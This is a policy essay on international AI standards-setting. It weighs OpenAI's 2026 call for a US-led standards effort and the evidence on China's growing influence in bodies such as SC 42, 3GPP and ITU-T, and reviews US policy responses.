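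Defenders of the present system can point out that universities and consumer groups already have ways to take part, though using them takes money and years of attention. A better argument is that people without technical knowledge may ask for requirements that nobody can test or meet.

Cooper wanted public research funding to encourage academics to contribute their results to standards, as the EU's does. This would help with both problems. Academics can test whether a draft standard does what its designers intend, and they can hold data that competing companies will not share with one another. Such funding would help researchers who study AI risk more than it would help consumers or workers. Copan and Fist's foundation could in principle pay for experts from any of these groups, but they singled out people from small and medium-sized firms.

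### OpenAI's call for Washington to lead

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which ends with a section headed "The United States should lead". OpenAI wanted an American-led international effort to write standards for the most capable models. The company was particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take on more of the work of developing their successors.

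OpenAI's proposal would work through national industry bodies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). It would build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries. The standards could cover how much AI research a company has automated, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official said the company wanted incident standards for both testing and real-world use.

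OpenAI wanted the US government to lead standards work without deciding which models companies could release. It wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. Twelve days earlier, Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and said industry-led standards should complement them.

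In this respect the proposal is close to the voluntary system Cooper defended, but it conflicts with her view on timing. OpenAI said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet, so companies have no product to sell. It also warned that people could lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood. If that is right, the harm could begin inside a laboratory before anything goes on sale, and waiting for a commercial signal would be a poor way to decide when to start standards work.

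OpenAI also has an interest in what the standards contain, because it would be one of the companies measured against them. It was already developing its own framework for reporting cases in which models violate human intent, and Lehane hoped the framework would inform federal policy. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards. The company also takes part in SC 42, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It would have a head start, as anyone who brings a draft to a standards committee does.

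OpenAI said the process should consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and should not favour particular companies. The independent experts would need information that only the laboratories now have, such as the share of their research that AI systems already do. Without it, they could comment on OpenAI's proposed measures but would struggle to tell whether the measures were any good.

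## How far does China's role threaten US interests, and what should Washington do?

On November 24, 2026, a Chinese official said China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). OpenAI had called for an American-led effort on AI standards two months earlier. American critics have warned since 2019 that China was organising to win the contest over these standards. The figure is harder to dismiss than most of those the critics have used, though it does not prove them right.

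### How the warning grew

At first, American officials avoided naming China. In an April 2019 answer to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Copan said that a "highly organized international competition" over standards now existed for the first time, but he did not name a country. In the main text of the August 2019 plan, NIST wrote that some governments play "a more centrally managed role" in standards work and use standards to support domestic industry, sometimes at the expense of open markets.

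By December 2024 Copan and Fist had written that China's government paid its experts to take part in standards bodies. Tews and Hogg (2025) made stronger charges in *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, writing that Chinese officials flood technical meetings with people and proposals and vote as a bloc. Their first example was New IP, a 2019 Chinese proposal at a United Nations telecommunications forum that they said would have replaced the open internet with one built for surveillance. China shelved it after Western governments objected, so the example shows China's ambition but also that Western opposition worked.

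In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accused Huawei's American affiliate, Futurewei, of the "capture of critical standards organizations". The accusation came in a letter requesting information at the start of an inquiry, so it is not a finding.

The evidence of vote steering is better. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), called this a blatant violation of the rules.

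Copan told the Senate subcommittee on July 21, 2026, that China was "seeking to dominate global technology standards". He said Chinese organisations' rate of accepted contributions to international standards had risen substantially in ten years. His main example was 3GPP, the consortium that writes mobile network standards. The ten largest sources of approved contributions to 5G included four Chinese organisations, led by Huawei, and two American companies, Qualcomm and Intel.

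### Does Copan's source support him?

Copan's footnote for the word "dominate" cites the Carnegie paper, but in that paper Sheehan and Feldgoise reject the "master narrative" in Washington that China is taking over standards bodies and manipulating them in pursuit of technological domination.

The paper expresses distrust of the Chinese Communist Party and acknowledges that Chinese participation is growing and that Beijing treats standards as strategically important. It therefore supports a weaker claim, that China wants more influence. It casts doubt on the best-known evidence of a master plan, a research project called China Standards 2035. The project's recommendations set off infighting among Chinese officials, who never fully adopted them.

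Copan could have found better support in *Standardizing the Future*, a study for the Atlantic Council by Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021). They wrote that Chinese government plans set out a "strategy for dominating technology markets and standards", but they thought the strategy was unlikely to succeed.

The footnote is more wrong about the threat than about the remedy. Sheehan and Feldgoise wanted more Americans in standards committees without excluding China, and Copan asked the Senate for much the same.

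### Why the sceptics are less worried

NIST once asked American organisations whether China was exerting undue influence on international standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise read the answers from fifteen private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations. One described a case, and two more said the concern existed. Their private conversations with standards professionals were consistent with these answers, but Sheehan and Feldgoise called their conclusion tentative because companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive response from Washington.

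Wilson (2020) had made a similar point in March 2020 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, speaking for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents over 70 technology companies. She said Chinese participation had caused procedural problems but had not tipped the competition in China's favour. When Chinese firms crowded some 3GPP meetings with proposals, working groups limited each company to one contribution per agenda item. Enforcing rules on who qualified to vote also helped.

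*Will China Set Global Tech Standards*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats 5G as an exception. Huawei and ZTE had influence there because their technology was ahead. That explanation is reassuring about standards in general but less so about AI, since Chinese firms could gain a similar lead in some part of the field.

Some of the sceptics have interests of their own. Wilson's members wanted to stay in committees that Chinese firms also attend. The Atlantic Council published its study with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American innovators, and recommended more public investment in American technology. The larger weakness is that most of this work is old, dating from 2020 to 2023.

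### Beijing's case for an equal place

Chinese officials say they want a voice, or *huayuquan* ("right to speak"), in rules that others wrote without them. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, traced this to a long-standing complaint that China was absent when other countries set the rules of the internet. China now has large AI companies with users abroad, and its government does not want to be left out again.

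Chinese officials in 2026 have emphasized fairness. The title of Xi Jinping's July 17 speech in Shanghai, as given in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), called for a "just and equitable system" of AI governance. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). Officials also present the 78 standards as "global public goods", meaning that other countries can use what Chinese industry has learned.

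Part of this case is strong. As Wilson told the commission, Western governments and engineers spent years urging China to join international standards bodies instead of writing its own standards at home. It would be odd to object to its participation now.

China has been less open to foreign firms at home. Wilson said it limited their participation in important technical committees and often drafted standards too fast for real discussion. A 2019 law promised foreign companies access to the committees, though she was waiting to see how officials applied it. In SC 42, China already has the equality it asks for, with one vote like every other participating country.

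### Attendance and proposals

Much of the American alarm is based on counts of people and documents. China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, a rise of 44 per cent. That put it third, behind the United Kingdom and Germany, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise. These figures are a weak measure of influence, because a country can join a committee without contributing much to it.

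In 2019, NIST collected data on participation in standards bodies, which the Biden administration later cited in its 2023 standards strategy as a reason for concern. *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, says NIST had gathered the data for the opposite purpose, to show the Trump administration's National Security Council that participation was broad and diverse. The sample covered a fairly small group of standards bodies, out of thousands, and was not representative. ITIF was attacking the strategy when it gave this account of NIST's motive, but the objection to the sample holds whatever the motive was.

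The number of proposals is a worse measure than attendance, because the Chinese government pays for proposals. Firms have split one proposal into several or pasted in material from the internet to collect more rewards, according to ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023). Other experts then spend days explaining why the proposals should not go forward. This practice has driven some American companies out of the ITU's standardisation arm, ITU-T, but it does not get Chinese technology into standards.

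Copan's 5G figures are better because they count approved contributions. But a company can accumulate approvals through either a high success rate or a large number of submissions. A company that gets 20 per cent of its 1,000 contributions approved has 200 approvals, while a rival that gets half of its 300 approved has only 150. Copan's ranking is therefore compatible with a study of 3GPP, cited by ITIF, in which contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established firms.

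### Leadership posts

The picture changes completely with the choice of organisation. These are Neaher and colleagues' figures for 2021:

| Position | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting members of 3GPP | 13% | 19% |
| Rapporteurs, who lead work on particular questions, in ITU-T | 4% | 28% |
| Working group chairs in the Internet Engineering Task Force | 56% | 3% |
| Secretariats of 11 JTC 1 subcommittees relevant to emerging technology | 45% | 0% |

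The United States held at least half the votes in eleven of the 39 organisations in the study, and China did in none. The ITU figures give Congress more reason to worry about China's role than the JTC 1 figures do. For AI, the JTC 1 figures matter most because the AI subcommittee, SC 42, is part of JTC 1.

China sought a larger role in SC 42. Ding and colleagues reported that countries competed hard for the secretariat before it went to ANSI. Beijing hosted the first meeting "as a consolation of sorts", and Wael Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, became chair. An official from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a government body, also became convener of a study group on computational methods.

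Diab is still the chair, according to ISO. The case shows how hard it can be to assign a leadership post to a country. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists Diab as "US", so the post counts as American by country, but in 2018 it would have counted as Chinese by employer. The Huawei job is documented only for that year, and Quality Digest's *Wael William Diab* describes a career of more than 25 years with leading Silicon Valley companies. ITIF points out that a chair can shape the agenda and decide who speaks when, even without a vote, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Diab favoured Huawei or China.

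### What it means to lead 78 standards

China's market regulator counts 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and security. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical bodies worked on them.

The regulator did not say how many of the 78 are finished, and it describes one of them, a guideline on the risks of generative AI written with several other countries, as a proposal. It also did not say which international organisations the 78 belong to, so China's share of SC 42's projects cannot be calculated. Many of the sectoral standards probably belong to other committees. There is no matching American count.

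This is still the strongest figure for those alarmed by China's role. ITIF's main argument against counting proposals was that real influence belongs to whoever writes a good first draft early, and a project's leader is well placed to do that. If most of the 78 are substantial projects in respected committees, China has gained the kind of influence the sceptics said mattered. If many are minor texts in weak committees, the count has the same fault as the old ones. A list of the projects, with their committees and current stages, would largely settle this, and NIST or ANSI could try to compile one.

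Chinese firms and officials coordinate on AI standards. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), written for European organisations that follow Chinese standards, describes a symposium that CESI held in Beijing on April 8, 2026. There, officials from three government agencies met companies including Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime. Huawei reported on SC 42, and Alibaba reported on the Internet Engineering Task Force's work on AI agents.

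American companies and agencies also meet in the US Technical Advisory Group to settle positions, so a meeting of this kind is not sinister in itself. But Chinese officials have much more power over the companies in the room than American officials do. The symposium was also partly about the weakness of Chinese AI firms going abroad, which were struggling to meet international standards and adapt to foreign rules.

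### Votes and adoption

Bloc voting is most useful where companies have their own votes. Companies have none in SC 42, so Beijing can't gain votes there by giving orders to Huawei and Alibaba and would need the support of other countries. Neaher and colleagues wrote that China relies on support in the ITU from the countries that benefit most from Chinese investment. The same could happen in SC 42, but neither they nor Sheehan and Feldgoise document a case.

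A standard that wins the vote can still fail in the market. China promoted its own third-generation mobile standard, which was incompatible with global technology, and Wilson said this slowed China's move to the fourth generation. Companies ignore many ITU-T standards because they do not trust the process. However, market rejection does not stop China from pushing a domestic standard through ITU-T and then requiring it at home as an "international" one, which disadvantages foreign firms while appearing to respect trade rules.

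Technology can also spread a standard without a vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over the standards used there. The companies' products are often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones. Wong and Fedasiuk argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights could entrench Chinese standards in the same way.

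They also note that a Chinese government think tank's AI safety benchmark includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. A country that adopted such a test would measure political obedience as part of safety.

In 2023 Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases, apart from some railways, in which Chinese companies had used standards to lock in foreign customers. This part of their argument most needs an update, because Chinese AI has spread since then. That spread also seems a bigger threat to American interests than anything documented in SC 42. Sending more engineers to committees would do little about it, because American edits to a terminology standard would not sway a ministry that buys Huawei's system for its lower price.

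International standards also influence China's own. China's national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk, published in October 2025, draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on the subject. SESEC expects Chinese customers to start asking suppliers for assessments under the Chinese standard. A foreign firm that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 should have done much of the work these require, which is a practical benefit of having China in the committee.

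### The Entity List and the empty chairs

The United States has already come close to separation, mostly by accident. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology. An engineer who explains a design at a standards meeting may be passing technology to everyone present, and the department's guidance did not make clear when this was allowed, so American companies stayed away from committees that Huawei attended. In March 2020 Wilson told the commission that the policy was "ceding ground to Huawei".

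According to ITIF, further damage came when some standards bodies moved their work to Europe or elsewhere to avoid American law and several Chinese firms started parallel projects at home, many of them closed to foreigners.

Washington drafted a rule to let American firms work with Huawei on 5G standards, but the Commerce Department took more than two years to issue guidance on the exemption for standards work, and that guidance was still not clear enough, according to ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2023). The confusion affected SPEC, whose members include Intel, Dell and Microsoft. SPEC makes software that measures the energy efficiency of servers, and it was unclear whether this counted as a standard. In 2023 the department decided that it did and that Huawei could return. By that August, neither Huawei nor the other Chinese companies that had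 left SPEC had returned.

Copan called the episode "a self-inflicted wound" in July 2026 and said it had damaged the positions of American companies and their partners. He was running NIST, part of the same department, when the restrictions began, but he did not say in his written testimony whether NIST objected.

The documented harm is in telecommunications and computing, not in AI. In March 2020, ten months after the listing, NIST was still working with Google, Intel and Microsoft in the American group for SC 42, so the rules had not driven every American company out of that committee. The episode is good evidence that exclusion can backfire, but it cannot show how much influence over AI standards the United States lost.

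### Exclusion or fuller attendance

Washington cannot expel China from ISO by itself. It could keep Americans away from Chinese participants, as it did by accident in 2019, or try to build rival bodies with its allies. Neaher and colleagues thought that European governments would refuse to join a campaign of exclusion because of their trade with China, and that the world would split into two blocs with different AI standards. The American and European experts whom Sheehan and Feldgoise consulted thought that shutting China out would probably destroy the international standards system.

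The evidence so far suggests that manipulation is uncommon and that the rules can stop it, at least outside the ITU, which weakens the case for excluding China. Export controls can still protect sensitive technology without exclusion if the exemption for standards meetings is clear.

Fuller attendance at standards meetings would be expensive. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite an estimate that one engineer's standards work costs more than $300,000 a year. They and ITIF propose letting companies claim such costs under research tax breaks. They also want faster visas for foreign experts, because delays push meetings to other countries, which then gain the advantage of hosting them.

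Larger delegations alone would not help much. Experts whom Neaher and colleagues interviewed suggested focusing on sustained participation instead, to strengthen relationships with the people who set standards. ITIF reported that some American officials could not vote in standards bodies because they had missed earlier meetings. Wilson proposed multi-year funding for government experts and an annual meeting of Americans who hold posts in standards bodies. These measures are cheap and would be worth taking even if the threat from China turned out to be small.

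### US policy since July 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and related executive orders told the State and Commerce departments to promote technology standards that reflect democratic values and resist authoritarian influence, according to Tews and Hogg. The policy is to compete inside standards bodies rather than leave them. Tews and Hogg wanted the government to go further and pay for American engineers to take part.

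Ten months later, Wong and Fedasiuk still described Washington as "leery of multilateral fora". They were writing mainly about diplomacy at the United Nations, where China has proposed a series of AI initiatives. NIST has kept contributing to SC 42, and it is using its zero drafts to try to gain the advantage of writing the first draft, though that project began before the Action Plan.

The US government wants more influence in technical committees, but the country is losing some of the researchers who could provide it. Copan told the Senate that grant cancellations, staff losses and uncertainty had disrupted American research and harmed international partnerships since 2025. He asked for standards to be taught in university science, business and law courses, but that would not help for ten years.
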